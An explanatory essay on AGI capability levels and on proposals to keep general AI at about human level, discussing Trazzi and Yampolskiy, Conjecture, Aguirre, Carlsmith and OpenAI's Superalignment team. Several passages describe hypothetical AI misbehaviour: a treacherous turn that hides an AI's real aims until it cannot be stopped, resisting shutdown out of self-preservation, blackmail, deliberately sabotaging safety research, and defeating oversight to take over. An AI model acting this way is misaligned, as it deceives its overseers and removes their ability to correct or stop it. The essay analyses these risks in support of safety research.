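# Human-level or superhuman: how capable general AI should be, and whether to fit it to particular professions

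## What "human-level" means as a target

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most kinds of cognitive work at least as well as people can, though authors differ on the exact bar. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, trace the goal from the Dartmouth AI conference of 1956 to the mission statement of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The human range on a given task runs from an ordinary adult to the best human expert.

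Companies that build general AI either choose a point on this scale to aim for or move up it without choosing. Some people want them to stop at about human ability. Others want systems far beyond it, and still others would set aside the general scale and build AI for the work of a particular profession, such as medicine. The debate is hard to follow without knowing what "human-level" means, and different authors mean quite different things by it.

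### Which humans

A developer could plausibly use "human-level" to describe systems with very different abilities at reading heart tracings. The median adult cannot read them at all, so a system that only matched the median adult would be useless on a cardiology ward. A system as good as the median cardiologist could work usefully alongside cardiologists. One as good as the best cardiologist alive would outperform nearly everyone it worked with, and one as good as all cardiologists combined would have no human equal.

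Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale that makes the choice explicit. Their framework, "Levels of AGI", sorts systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover.

| Level | Bar | Example that covers one kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
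| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) |

The percentiles are based on adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level when it reaches the bar on most cognitive tasks, and it may perform at a higher level on some of them. "Levels of AGI" does not specify how many tasks count as "most", but it suggests a very high percentage, probably short of 100, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

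Older definitions of AGI correspond to different rows of this table. Morris and colleagues match the definition of AGI as a machine that does the cognitive tasks people typically do to "Competent". They place the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", nearer "Exceptional". Two laboratories could therefore both promise AGI while one aims at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and the other at the 99th.

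The comparison group matters as much as the percentile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes testing systems against a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, a system's score would be the share of the sample it beats. This is a much lower bar for specialist work. A system could beat 99% of the sample at writing proofs and still be a poor mathematician, because most people who finished school have never written a proof.

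The top of the human range is hard to measure for a different reason. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their highest mark rather than the sample's maximum, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They also concede that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability, so the world's best expert will probably be missing from it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. It treats the pooled knowledge and skills of all such adults as superhuman. That seems right, because a group can do better than its members. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several ways this can happen. For example, a trivia team can adopt whichever answer its members find most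 credible, and a market can combine what many traders know. A target of "all experts combined" is therefore superhuman, even if people call it human-level.

Definitions of superintelligence also differ on how far a system must exceed humans. "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, counts a general system as superintelligent if it outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks, by any margin. Bostrom's definition, which Hendrycks and colleagues adopt, requires it to *greatly* exceed people. A system slightly better than the best human at everything would therefore meet only the first definition.

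### Faster, more numerous or better

Choosing which people to compare a system with doesn't settle in what respect it should match them. Bostrom separates three ways of exceeding people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on them, compares them to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain. Running at ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, even if it were no cleverer than the person it copies. The thesis claim is plausible, because four hours at that speed amount to 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and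 a half years without sleep.

*Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, uses Bostrom's definition of the term as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. No such system exists yet. The closest is a large corporation, which can design every part of a smartphone although no single employee could. But *are corporations superintelligent*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, points out that no number of employees can program an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move.

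Quality superintelligence means thinking at least as fast as a person and qualitatively much better. Bostrom compares the difference to the gap between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees would not design a bridge even if they had unlimited time and there were more of them.

A system can be human-level in one of these respects and far beyond people in another. For example, a program might be exactly as good as the median software engineer, while its owner runs 10,000 copies, each at fifty times human speed. A test of any one copy's work would place it at the 50th percentile, or "Competent", but if the work divides neatly, the owner has the output of 500,000 median engineers. *Superintelligence 5* lists, among the advantages Bostrom sees in digital minds, components ten million times faster than neurons and the freedom to duplicate a mind at will. A developer who promises human-level AI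 has therefore promised very little unless it also specifies how fast the system will run and how many copies there will be.

How much the numbers add is disputed. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* claimed, from his own counts, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, so that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Both explanations fit the record and neither side offered much data, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to treat the figure of 500,000 engineers as an upper bound. However, Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so an AI that leads only in speed or numbers might gain other advantages too.

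Existing measures differ on whether to include speed. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and networks, and recommend measuring it separately. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as one of their ten abilities.

### Uneven profiles

The "level" of an actual AI system is closer to a set of numbers, one for each capability, than to a single number. This capability profile is very uneven, or what researchers call "jagged".

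Hendrycks and colleagues based their test for AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The test covers ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10% of the total score. A system that passes every task in all ten scores 100% and counts as AGI. They used the test to score two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

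| Ability (maximum 10 each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, agrees that the 2025 systems fail the well-educated-adult bar, since the bar requires parity across the whole profile. It also finds that the definition leaves unclear whether a system can pass by performing well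 when a person prompts it or must manage on its own.

For anyone who wants to hold AI *at* human level, a further limit is that the score measures how far a system falls short of an educated adult but not how far it exceeds one. Each ability is capped at ten points. The mathematics tasks run from arithmetic to calculus, so a model that passes them gets ten points whether or not it can also solve open research problems.

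By late 2026 that blind spot was large. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues listed mathematics among the tasks where chatbots had reached only "Emerging". Three years later, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that after an upgrade a model began to answer long-standing open problems one after another. He linked this and a similar jump in computer security to falling log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that OpenAI's models now resolve such problems consistently. These are OpenAI's statements about its own models, and a problem can stay open because few people tried it. Even so, a system that regularly answers questions professional mathematicians had left unanswered is at or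 above the top of the human range in that field.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes much of AI systems' trouble with long projects to weak metacognition, the habit of monitoring one's own work and correcting course. People recover from errors that would otherwise pile up, even when they are worse than the machine at each step. As an invented example, suppose a research task has 200 steps, and a system gets each one right 99% of the time but never notices a slip. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A person who slips on 3% of steps but catches 95% of the slips has an effective error rate of 0.15% per step and finishes cleanly about 74% of the time. A model could therefore look superhuman on a hard one-hour problem but unreliable on a month-long project. The paper assumes, but does not claim to have proved, that missing abilities of this kind explain the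 jagged profile.

Ten bars probably understate the unevenness, too. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) stresses that failures are local and hard to foresee, and that a small change in the phrasing or length of a request can turn a good answer into a bad one. It cites a field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and degraded it on others that looked similar. Burnell and colleagues also point out that the profile belongs to the whole system, including the model's tools and instructions. Changing the tools therefore changes the level even if the model stays the same, much as a person does better sums with a calculator.

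### Target and ceiling

A target level is the level of capability that developers aim to reach. A ceiling is a level that they agree not to exceed, or that a regulator forbids them to exceed. A company that aims for a competent AGI and keeps increasing its capability after that has a target but no ceiling. The limits that OpenAI proposed alongside its figures are ceilings, which laboratories would not cross until they could monitor their systems better.

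A system with an even ability profile could easily meet the human-level target while staying within the ceiling, but a jagged profile makes this harder. Let *aᵢ* be a system's level on ability *i*, *hᵢ* the human bar on that ability and *cᵢ* the ceiling. The system reaches the target when *aᵢ ≥ hᵢ* for every ability, so one weak ability is enough to miss it. It stays within the ceiling when *aᵢ ≤ cᵢ* for every ability, so one strong ability is enough to exceed it. A system can therefore exceed the ceiling in mathematics years before it meets the target in memory. On the evidence above, the leading systems of late 2026 are roughly in this position.

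This changes what a human-level target means. A decade ago, it could mean building up to that level and stopping. Now it means holding back or reshaping systems that already exist, either by leaving their strong abilities where they are while the weak ones catch up, or by training systems that are deliberately worse at some things than today's. The target also has to specify which abilities it covers, because a human-level ceiling on every ability would forbid Stockfish and the pocket calculator, which probably no one wants. Some strengths are clearly more worrying than others, and the order in which they arrive also matters. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that masters chemical engineering before it acquires strong ethical reasoning.

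People who have thought about the choice hold roughly four positions. Some would keep general AI at about human level permanently. Some would stop near human level first and raise the ceiling as methods for checking AI systems improve. Some would aim above human level from the start, because they want AI to do what people cannot. Some would set aside the general scale and build AI to do what a doctor or another professional needs to be able to do.

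## The case for keeping general AI at about human level

Most people who would hold general AI at about human level worry that nobody could supervise a mind much more capable than their own. They argue that people can check work of a kind they could do themselves, and that societies have long managed minds of human ability. They add that people can lift a limit on capability later but couldn't recall a superintelligence that turned out badly. They also think most of AI's benefits don't require a system that outperforms people at everything.

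Someone could accept some of these arguments and reject others. Three proposals are attempts to turn them into a design or a rule, and each would limit something different.

### Work that people can check

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that anyone who could predict a top chess program's moves could also beat it. Being unable to predict the program hardly matters in chess, because it only plays chess and the result of the game shows how good its moves were. It matters much more when a system writes a contract or security software, where a mistake might not show for years. An engineer can review another engineer's bridge design because she knows how she would have done it and where people usually go wrong. If an AI system reached the design by reasoning she couldn't have followed, she has to rely on the system's explanation or wait to see whether the bridge stands.

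This argument is strongest where errors take a long time to appear. It is weaker where checking is much easier than doing, since a mathematician can often verify a proof she would never have found. A human-level ceiling is therefore stricter than checking requires in some fields, and it may be too loose in others, because people can't read everything a fast system produces, even if they could have written any page of it. Researchers can test how well people check systems more capable than themselves.

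The argument from experience comes from Conjecture, a London start-up that worked on AI safety. Its February 2023 proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, argued that laws and institutions are built on the unstated assumption that everyone they govern has roughly human abilities. For example, many firms require two people to approve a large payment. The rule works because one clerk usually can't fool the other, and it would fail against someone who could talk any clerk into anything. Conjecture claimed that people know roughly what other people can do and that the damage people do usually stays within limits a society can bear, though it did not claim that people are safe or good.

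A commenter under the proposal disputed even this, arguing that societies plainly don't know how to build corporations whose leaders behave safely. Those leaders were racing one another to build AI, the commenter said, and some organisations founded for AI safety had joined in. The commenter quoted Conjecture's own complaint about the race as evidence.

This objection is fair, and it is strongest if Conjecture is right about AI. In Conjecture's view, people of ordinary ability, working in ordinary institutions, were building something that could end civilisation, which would be damage well beyond bearable limits.

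Experience with people may also be a poor guide to AI systems of the same ability. For example, having a second copy of the same model approve a payment is a weaker check than having a second person approve it, because both copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Slower hardware and built-in mistakes

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) suggest making AGI safer by keeping it no more capable than an average person. They call an AI "artificially stupid" at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to match human ability at that task. Game designers often weaken their programs on purpose too. For example, an enemy in a shooting game may miss its first shot so that the player notices where the attack is coming from.

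One proposal is to estimate what the human brain can do and limit general AI to that level or below. The brain has an estimated 100 billion neurons with roughly 5,000 synapses each, or 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses in total. At one bit per synapse, it stores at most about 10¹⁵ bits.

| Resource | Estimate for people | Proposed limit for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most about 10¹⁵ bits | Perhaps 10⁷ bits, and no more than 10 gigabytes |
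| Working memory | About seven items, give or take two | Two or three pointers to stored items |
| Reaction time | Up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image | Artificial delays that grow with the difficulty of the decision |
| Computing power | At most about 10¹⁷ operations a second | Fewer operations than a brain uses for the same task |

The storage limit is far below the human estimate because a machine might store knowledge much more compactly than a brain. With more than about 10 gigabytes, the system could hold a compressed copy of the English Wikipedia, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy count as a form of quality superintelligence. Hardware prices would not keep a system this small, since they estimate that storage matching the capacity of a human brain cost at most $50,000 in 2017.

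Today's technology is poorly suited to these limits. Aguirre notes that leading models contain up to trillions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes per weight, a model with one trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, or 200 times the limit.

The limit on computing power, by contrast, may be too generous. By Aguirre's estimate, the original GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations to produce one token, a word or part of a word, and human thought runs at about seven tokens a second. A machine with 10¹⁷ operations a second could run GPT-4 at about 180 tokens a second, about 25 times the human pace. The two kinds of operation are only loosely comparable, but limiting a machine to roughly the brain's computing power clearly doesn't ensure that it runs at human speed.

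Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that an AI might do much more than a person with the same number of operations, because evolution did not optimise the brain's algorithms for every task. They also concede that an AI held to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent, just as a chess grandmaster who thinks slowly still beats a quick beginner.

For this reason, the proposal adds limits in software. Designers would forbid the AI to rewrite its own code, and perhaps encrypt the code. They would also give it some human biases from a list of 14. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things take, is supposed to stop it from planning a takeover successfully. Status quo bias would make it prefer to leave things as they are. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people are watching, so that it would behave the same with or without supervision.

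This part of the proposal is not very convincing. The planning fallacy hasn't stopped people from carrying out many coups. Confirmation bias, which is also on the list, would only entrench beliefs the AI already held, and it would entrench a dangerous belief as firmly as a belief that helping people is useful. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves warn that designers should add biases with caution. They also argue that an AI of human ability couldn't persuade its supervisors to change its code, but fraudsters of ordinary human ability persuade people to do things every day.

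Human ability is also hard to define exactly. To specify it fully, a designer would need to know which questions people can answer in a given time and which mistakes they would make. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that this is at least as hard as building an AI that can pass for a person in any conversation. Designers could still set rough upper limits, but they couldn't expect those limits to match human ability closely.

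The two authors list further weaknesses in their design. It assumes that the first AGI will imitate the parts of a human brain with neural networks, but large language models have since taken a different route. Blocking self-improvement might be very difficult, and might conflict with corrigibility, which is a system's readiness to let people correct it. An AI under such tight limits might not be generally intelligent. And people who later wanted to raise the limit on capability could not develop the design into a safe superintelligence.

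### Systems that reason as people do

Conjecture's proposal, Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), focuses on how a system reasons rather than on its hardware. It would produce systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

Conjecture proposed to copy human reasoning without copying neurons. A component could be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as its output matched what a person's reasoning would produce and nothing unexplained happened in the background. The company used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing how. It accepted that some Magic would remain, but its engineers would keep track of where. Rust programmers similarly label the sections of code where the usual memory-safety guarantees don't apply.

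Conjecture wanted people to trust a CoEm because they could understand the system itself. People might instead trust a whole brain emulation because they trust the person it copies, even though they can't understand the copy any better than the original.

Conjecture also offered a test, which was that an organisation should go on behaving much as before if it replaced some of its staff with CoEms. When a CoEm failed, it should fail in the ways people do, and it should take on new tasks as readily as a paid worker does. Conjecture expected that designers could mostly leave out emotions and desires.

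Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) described a library of human-level modules, each for a specific task, with a person involved in running the whole system. The design excluded ever-larger models, autonomous agents and swarms of agents. Conjecture thought that if the design worked, the main danger would shift from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers didn't intend, to misuse by people.

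The proposal didn't explain how to build any of this. Conjecture said it would share few technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could, so outsiders couldn't tell which components it had in mind or what experiment would count as progress. This matters because Conjecture also conceded that much of human intuition is Magic. An engineer who wants to reproduce a scientist's judgement step by step needs to know the steps, and scientists often can't state them.

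Limiting each module might also fail to limit the whole system. A large enough library of human-level modules might together exceed the range of human ability, much as a large corporation can do more than any one of its employees.

A company that adopted CoEm while its rivals kept training black boxes would probably fall behind in the race to AGI. This is a more serious problem than the missing detail, which Conjecture could have supplied later. Conjecture admitted that its path was slower, and compared the difference to that between the chess programs Deep Blue, which took a great deal of specialised human work, and AlphaZero, which is in some sense simpler and much stronger.

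A successful CoEm might also speed up the race. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in an interview that he expected a CoEm would be easy to make superhuman by changing some variables, and that the result would be deadly. A rival who stole or copied the design could therefore make a superhuman version. Leahy proposed keeping the system secure with the help of national governments, so the safety of the design depends heavily on who controls it.

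By the end of 2024, Conjecture had changed its emphasis. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) present the company's work as a branch of software engineering. They want computers to carry out the kind of written instructions a manager might give an intern, with the testing and maintenance that good software gets. Cognitive Emulation became the fifth and last phase of their roadmap, although they wrote that they had already done a fair amount of work on it. In spring 2025, the newest articles on Conjecture's website still dated from December 2024, and two of the three taught readers to make simple games and apps with a tool called Tactics.

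The blogger gcoleman86 writes in *The Man Who Built AI Says It Could Kill Us All* that Leahy left Conjecture in March 2026 and became the American director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. If that is right, CoEm's best-known advocate has stopped building bounded systems and now works to persuade governments to stop the development of unbounded ones.

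### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre, a physics professor, thinks "human-level" is too vague a basis for a rule because human and AI abilities are uneven. He looks instead at three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks the danger comes from a system with a high degree of all three, a combination that so far only people have.

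*Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *Engineering the future* classes AI systems as least problematic when they have only one of three properties: autonomy, generality or high capability. Examples are a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and the Go program AlphaGo (highly capable). Systems with two of these properties are more useful and riskier, and would need major efforts to manage.

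A system that is capable, general and autonomous would be more dangerous than one with only two of those properties. A capable general system with little autonomy needs a person to act on its answers. A capable autonomous system with a narrow scope doesn't do anything outside its field. A general autonomous system of modest ability might cause trouble, but people could outwit it. A system with all three properties has none of these limits. Aguirre imagines one running the diagnoses, clinical trials and staff rotas of a research hospital. The same system could blackmail thousands of people at once for a crime syndicate.

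He would therefore prohibit superintelligence and full AGI, which he defines as a system that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts. He calls what remains "Tool AI", which explicitly includes general systems "at human but not superhuman level". Two of his categories fall below the prohibited level. "Human-competitive" systems perform a range of tasks about as well as an average person, and sometimes better. "Expert-competitive" systems perform most tasks as well as an expert but have limited autonomy. He wants enormous care as systems approach the prohibited level.

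The rule suits systems with uneven abilities better than a ceiling on every ability would. It doesn't restrict Stockfish or pocket calculators, because neither is general or autonomous. It also allows developers to combine narrow superhuman parts with a general human-level one, as long as people can supervise the combined system.

Even for systems that stay below the line, Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions and wants guarantees on whatever a system does by itself. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. He hopes for mathematical proofs about AI, for example that a person can always shut a program down, but such proofs currently work only for simple properties of quite short programs. He would back the rule with law and limits on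 computing power.

Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that society could probably manage AI tools that stayed comparable to the best systems then available. He thought that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, might already be competitive with experts in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences if it had the right tools. OpenAI says its models have since begun to answer open research problems consistently. The leading systems have therefore probably moved beyond the range he considered manageable, at least in mathematics. To apply his rule now, developers would have to restrict how independently these systems act or how wide a range of tasks they can do.

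*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they could do so and still have useful general agents. Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, separates the attributes that make an agent safe, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, from those that make it perform well. He lists 13 performance attributes, including autonomy, self-motivation, creativity and lifelong learning. He argues that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all of them, because it would constantly meet situations nobody had planned for. Without them, it would keep asking for instructions or making bad choices.

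The same attributes allow an agent to deceive, disobey and do harm. A creative agent that sets its own intermediate goals can choose harmful ways to achieve a harmless aim. An agent that keeps learning can drift from the values its makers gave it. Minai adds that even fairly modest performance attributes could let an agent improve itself step by step, so a human-level agent might not stay at human level. He concludes that perfect control is impossible in principle, and that developers can hope at most for "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all of the time, as with well-behaved people or trained animals.

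If Minai is right, Aguirre cannot have both useful general agents and guaranteed control. However, Minai's argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment. The claim that a general system needs all 13 attributes to be useful also looks too strong. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so it hardly counts as a lifelong learner, but it got full marks in reading, writing and mathematics. Aguirre observes that most people experience current general systems as something like a smart but limited temp who makes them more productive. Minai's trade-off probably applies more to robots and agents that act alone for long periods than to systems that answer questions or work under close supervision.

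Minai also supports part of the human-level case. He wants AGI agents to be more like living creatures, so that people and agents can understand each other's minds reasonably well. Developers would train an agent in stages, teaching it values at each stage, much as children learn them. He also thinks people couldn't restrain agents much more intelligent than themselves, just as chimpanzees can't restrain people.

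Minai's position here is close to Conjecture's, but they disagree about what to copy. Conjecture wanted human reasoning with most of the emotions and desires removed, while Minai thinks an agent can't work without drives such as curiosity and self-preservation. An AI built his way would have a more familiar mind, but its drive for self-preservation would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

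### What people would give up

Aguirre thinks the world would lose little by doing without superhuman general AI. People have barely begun to use existing systems. Narrow systems already exceed people at recognising images and at some kinds of scientific prediction, and his rule would let them keep improving. He argues that physics doesn't need an artificial nuclear physicist because it has human ones, who would do better work with better tools. He would rather give such tools to millions of human experts than build a data centre full of artificial geniuses.

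He admits that cures for diseases would take longer this way and calls that a real drawback. But he replies that even the best medicines would be of little use if unstable AI led to war or social collapse.

The argument works well where a field is stuck on one well-defined problem, such as predicting the shape of a protein. A narrow tool can solve that, and biologists can do the rest. The argument seems weaker where there aren't enough experts to use the tools, but a human-level ceiling still permits general systems that could do much of the work of an ordinary doctor or engineer in those places. The ceiling does rule out help with problems that no human expert can solve, even with good narrow tools.

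Nobody knows how much that is worth, and Keep the Future Human gives no estimate. OpenAI's general models have reportedly solved open mathematical problems, which suggests that it is worth something, but a system that did only mathematics might have solved them too.

### The argument from reversibility

*Keep the Future Human* argues that even if superhuman AI would bring enormous benefits, rushing to build it risks far more than waiting. People can still build it once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still benefit, but if they rush and get it wrong, they may not get a second attempt. Aguirre calls the step to much more powerful, independent systems a "momentous and irreversible decision" that humanity as a whole should take deliberately.

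One reason to keep general AI at about human level is that people probably couldn't build a superintelligence, watch how it behaved and then decide whether to keep it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy draw on Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while people can still stop it and reveals its real aims only when they can't. An AI of human ability might try the same thing, but its supervisors would have a reasonable chance of catching it, and of stopping it if they did.

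A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let *V* be the value of a future in which superintelligence goes well, and suppose that a catastrophe leaves nothing. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if people build it now, *q* the chance if they wait, and *C* the cost of the delay. Building now is worth (1 − *p*)*V* on average, and waiting is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *C*. Waiting is therefore better when

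(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*.

If waiting cut the risk from 10% to 2%, to use invented numbers, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it sacrificed less than 8% of the value of a good future. Anyone who thinks that a good future could last a very long time could therefore accept a long delay.

The inequality also shows how the argument can fail. If people learn nothing useful while they wait, *q* equals *p* and the delay is a pure loss. If a careful developer waits and a reckless one does not, *q* may be higher than *p*. "Almost everyone" leaves out the people who die in the meantime of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Someone who gives much more weight to people alive today than to future generations will put *C* higher and *V* lower.

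A human-level ceiling may also be harder to reverse than it sounds. A hospital that has replaced half its staff with human-level systems can't simply switch them off. Minai expects millions or even billions of small, independent agents at large in the world, and he thinks kill switches for them would be futile. But people can lift a ceiling too early as easily as at the right time, especially with a design like CoEm, if Leahy was right that changing a few variables would be enough to lift it.

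None of the three proposals asks for a ceiling that lasts forever. Conjecture hoped to use its bounded systems to work out how to align superintelligent ones. Aguirre would allow more powerful systems once people have the scientific understanding and the institutions to build them safely. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's design can't lead to a safe superintelligence, but they regard this as a limitation and call for work to generalise the design. A "permanent" ceiling in this debate is therefore one with no scheduled end, and those who want to raise it have to show that doing so is safe.

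## The case for stopping near human level first and raising the ceiling later

Like Conjecture, some people would hold general AI near human level for a while, so that it can do the research needed to make stronger systems safe. Developers would raise the ceiling whenever the research justified it, and AI might eventually far exceed human ability. For the plan to work, AI has to become useful for safety research before it becomes too dangerous to use, and somebody has to judge when each increase is justified.

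### OpenAI's automated alignment researcher

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever explained that existing methods relied on human supervision, and that people couldn't reliably supervise a model much smarter than themselves. They proposed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence in steps.

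"Human-level" described only how well each copy would think. OpenAI meant to run a great many copies, so the first stage was more ambitious than it sounded.

The team planned to train the first automated researcher using other AI systems to help people judge work that was hard to evaluate. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, the host summarised the plan as building a trustworthy human-level researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. Much of the difficulty is in making the researcher trustworthy, since an untrustworthy one could pass its faults on to every system it helped to align.

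OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, but the team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and that OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. These people spoke anonymously and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

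OpenAI therefore abandoned the plan before anyone could find out whether it worked. The episode mainly shows what can happen to a safety promise when there is no agreed way to measure it, and it is weak evidence about automated alignment research.

### A range between useful and dangerous

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), makes the general argument for using AI this way. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which help build still more capable ones. In the other, AI systems help people make AI safe, which lets people safely use more capable systems for the next round of safety work. He thinks that if AI labour speeds up only the first loop, AI will probably soon become too capable to control, unless developers hold back a great deal.

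Carlsmith calls the best time for the second loop the "sweet spot". AI is then capable enough to improve safety work radically but can't overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Let *U* be the capability at which AI becomes that useful and *D* the capability at which it could overpower people despite their precautions. If capability grows at a rate *g*, the time available is

(*D* − *U*) / *g*.

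Suppose, with invented numbers, that *D* is 10 points above *U* and AI gains 20 points a year. Developers then have six months. If they halve the pace, they have a year, and if better precautions also raise *D* by 10 points, they have two years.

This is a reason to slow down in the sweet spot rather than earlier, because people could then use AI for safety work that they would otherwise have to do mostly themselves. If developers will only hold back for a limited time in total, they should perhaps save most of it for then. Carlsmith doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, because companies that practise slowing down early may find it easier later. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards danger while promising to slow down at the last second.

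He also admits that the sweet spot may not exist. *D* could lie below *U*, so that AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful enough. Even if it does exist, developers could pass through it in weeks, or stay in it but fail to get good work out of their systems, either because people can't tell good safety research from bad or because the systems deliberately do it badly.

Connor Leahy of Conjecture and his colleagues objected in 2024, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that plans of this kind have an "ordering error". They argued that people must solve alignment before they can safely use AI to help, but that the plans assume it will be solved along the way. Carlsmith's idea partly answers this, because in the sweet spot people rely on an AI having no opportunity to take over, so they don't have to trust its motives. But precautions against a takeover don't stop an AI from quietly writing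 bad research, so Leahy's objection still applies there unless people can check the research independently.

Carlsmith acknowledges that a single number for capability also hides differences between skills. A system might become dangerously good at hacking while it was still a mediocre alignment researcher. To stay in the sweet spot longer, developers would have to control the mix of skills as well as the overall level, for example by holding back a model's hacking skills while its research skills improved.

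*Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) explored a different use for the intermediate system. The "AI Nanny" would be mildly superhuman, with powers of surveillance, and would prevent anyone from building a dramatically more intelligent AI, either forever or until people understood how to do it well. Goertzel thought humanity might also want the Nanny's protection against nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

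Unlike a voluntary ceiling, the AI Nanny would solve the problem of reckless rivals. However, it would need to be extremely powerful to watch and stop everyone. According to *Nanny AI*, a LessWrong explainer, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully benevolent AI. If they are right, the AI Nanny can't provide time to solve those problems, because people would have to solve them before building it safely. An automated researcher would require less, since it needs no power over anyone.

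### What automated researchers have done so far

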